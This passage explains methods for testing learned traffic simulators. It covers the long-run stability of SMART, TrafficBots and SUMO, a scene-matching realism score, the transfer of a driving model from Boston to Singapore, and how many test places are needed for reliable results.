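In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) ran the rule-based simulator SUMO and two learned simulators for 60 seconds, starting from Waymo scenes. The table also gives the simulators' scores on the ordinary eight-second WOSAC test from 2024.

| Simulator | WOSAC score, 8 s | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
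| SMART | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

TrafficBots did better than SUMO in the eight-second test but far worse over 60 seconds, so a short test can rank simulators in the wrong order for long simulations. Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long runs than the learned simulators. The comparison with TrafficBots supports this, but the results for SMART are mixed. SMART left the road more often than SUMO but had slightly fewer collisions, and SUMO has an advantage on the off-road measure because it moves most vehicles along a network of lanes. The Waymo recordings last only 20 seconds, so they provide no human collision or off-road rates to compare with the 60-second results.

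In one of the SMART runs, cars waited properly at a large junction until 48 seconds into the simulation. Then the left-turning drivers failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several cars crashed. Liang attributes long-run failures to accumulated errors. That may be right, but it's also possible that SMART never learned to yield in this situation and the situation didn't arise earlier in the run. A tester could find out by starting new simulations from recorded scenes in which both directions are about to set off. If the cars crash there too, the length of the run isn't the cause.

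*A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) describes a much longer run, in which a learned model controlled all the vehicles at a junction for 4,000 seconds. The reference was traffic generated by SUMO, which researchers can rerun, unlike real traffic. A good match shows that the model can imitate SUMO for over an hour, but doesn't show that it drives like people. Vehicles stayed for only 28 seconds on average, so a typical driver's mistakes had little time to build up, although a badly formed queue could still affect later arrivals.

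### Finding recorded scenes to compare with

In a long simulation, the simulated road users after a while no longer correspond to the recorded ones, so the tester can't compare them one by one, even with a long recording. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (2025) presents InfGen, a model that adds and removes road users during 30-second runs. Its developers therefore also compare the number of road users present over time. This shows whether traffic thins out or piles up, but not how anyone drives.

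Another option is to compare each stretch of the simulation with all the recordings pooled. Xiao and colleagues object that this penalises a fast road for differing from the slow traffic that dominates the dataset. They instead look for recorded scenes that resemble the simulation at that moment.

Their program cuts a 31.1-second run into short overlapping windows, each starting half a second after the last. A neural network trained to generate traffic scenes turns each window into two sets of numbers, $z_{\text{users}}$ for the road users and $z_{\text{map}}$ for the map, and does the same for the recordings. For each simulated window, the program picks the recorded windows with the smallest value of

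$$W_2(z_{\text{users}},\hat z_{\text{users}})+\lambda\,W_2(z_{\text{map}},\hat z_{\text{map}}),$$

where $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance, $\hat z$ refers to the recording, and $\lambda$ sets how much the map matters. It then scores the simulated driving against these matches, using features like those in WOSAC.

To check the method, Xiao and colleagues ran 63 variants of SMART and CAT-K for eight seconds, which is short enough to use the official WOSAC score. The new score correlated with the official one at 0.83, and the pooled comparison at 0.74. For speed, acceleration and turning, the pooled comparison correlated negatively with the official score, so it tended to give higher scores to less realistic variants.

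The check is weaker evidence that the new score works after 25 seconds, because the scene's own log is still a close match in an eight-second simulation, but no such log exists later in a long run. In a separate test, the program found a window from the scene's own log about 85% to 90% of the time. A stricter check would remove each scene's own log from the database before computing the correlation.

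The results also depend on good matches. When Xiao and colleagues excluded the most similar 80% of recorded scenes, InfGen overtook SMART, although the two scores differed by less than 0.01 both before and after. They conclude that accurate matching is essential. This is a serious limitation for new road layouts, where even the best match in the database may be poor.

Matching can also hide a simulation that is going wrong. SMART and CAT-K don't replace vehicles that leave, so their streets slowly empty. The program then matches them to emptier recorded scenes, and the scores for vehicles entering and leaving rise as the traffic disappears. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare the numbers of vehicles entering and leaving with those in all the recordings, using a measure that doesn't reward a simulator for adding no vehicles, and combine the result with the driving score. Their own model,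 RosettaSim, has the highest combined score, 0.762, against 0.738 for SMART. SMART scores higher on driving alone, 0.760 against 0.741, which they attribute to its emptier roads offering fewer chances to collide.

The matched scenes can show whether simulated drivers behave normally in the traffic around them, but not whether that traffic should have formed. A simulated queue that never clears could resemble a recorded queue in every time window, so a tester would also have to check how long queues last.

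### From Boston to Singapore

For the city test, Wang and colleagues trained a model to imitate drivers in 3,200 Boston scenes and let it control all moving vehicles in the 800 Singapore test scenes. Each vehicle received a destination and succeeded by coming within 2 m of it in nine seconds. The realism score is a version of the WOSAC score based on the recorded Singapore drivers.

| Model tested in Singapore | Success rate | Realism score |
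|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Trained in Boston | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Trained in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Trained in Boston, then practised on Singapore maps | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers' actions, rounded to the model's steps | 88.3% | 0.806 |

A model trained in another city had a success rate of 42% in Singapore, while a model trained on the same number of Singapore scenes reached only 55%. The change of city therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points. Most of the remaining failures probably reflect a weak model trained on too little data. Without the locally trained model for comparison, a tester would greatly overestimate the effect of changing cities.

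In Singapore, the Boston model's most common problem was leaving the road, which happened in 36.0% of cases, while 3.9% involved a collision. A model trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston, which in one scene led to a head-on crash after 3.6 seconds. Mirroring the Singapore maps so that traffic kept to the right barely improved the success rate of models trained in Boston, so the side of the road explains only a small part of the difficulty.

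Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston model further on Singapore maps by having it drive among copies of itself. They rewarded it for reaching its destination and penalised it for collisions, leaving the road, and straying too far from its original behaviour. They did not train it on recorded Singapore trajectories, but they used the logs to estimate traffic density and typical speeds.

The higher realism score after practice comes mainly from the model staying on the road. The map part of the score rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.87, but the part for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The model learned to handle Singapore's streets without learning to move more like the people who drive there, which may be a good tradeoff for driving software but is a poor one for simulated traffic.

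The model was trained on maps from the same district as the test scenes, so the 87–94% success rate measures its performance in new traffic but not in a new place. Only the 42% figure measures its performance in a city absent from its training data.

Scores from different cities aren't directly comparable either. The recorded drivers' actions, before rounding, score 0.831 in Boston and 0.858 in Singapore. This difference of 0.027 is larger than the 0.022 gap between the Boston-trained and Singapore-trained models when both are tested in Singapore. A tester who compared a model's scores in its training city and in another city could easily mistake a difference between the cities for a change in realism.

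Wang and colleagues cite other work with similar results, in which models that predict trajectories perform poorly in new cities even after training on large datasets, and driving software has substantially higher collision rates there. The self-driving company Wayve has shown that large models can work without local data in cities enough like those they trained on, but the company needs local recordings where traffic is distinctly different.

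### Counting places instead of clips

A test in one new city may contain thousands of clips, but they all share the same road design, traffic laws and driving customs. If a tester samples $m$ places with $n$ independent clips in each, the standard error of the average result is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{place}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{clip}}^2}{mn}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{place}}$ is the spread of true success rates between places and $\sigma_{\text{clip}}$ is the spread between clips in one place. Suppose success rates average about 50% and vary between cities with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Three cities with 800 clips each give a standard error of 5.9 points. Ten times as many clips from the same cities reduce it only to 5.8, while spreading the original 2,400 clips over 12 cities reduces it to 3.1.

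The same applies to a simple pass-or-fail result. If a model passes in all of $m$ randomly chosen places, the tester can be 95% confident that it would pass in at least a fraction $0.05^{1/m}$ of such places. That is 37% for three places and 55% for five, the number of junctions in the Leeds crash study. To show with the same confidence that the model would pass in at least 95% of places, the tester needs 59 passes without a failure.

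These figures assume that the tested places are a random sample of the places where the developer wants to use the simulator. Usually, the tested places are ones where a company had already chosen to record traffic. Passing the tests there supports a claim about similar places, but is much weaker evidence about a city with different junctions or driving customs.

Testing in a new city can also reveal that an agent relies on a local coincidence. The agent in the earlier left-turn example turns in front of 80% of slowing cars, which is right only where 80% of them are slowing for a yellow light. In a city where only half are, real drivers would turn in front of 65% of slowing cars (0.5 × 90% on yellow + 0.5 × 40% on green), while the agent would still turn in front of 80%. In a city with the same 80% share, the agent would pass despite the fault. Testers looking for such faults should choose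 places that differ in their signals, layouts and driving customs, but an average over places chosen this way doesn't estimate performance in a typical place.
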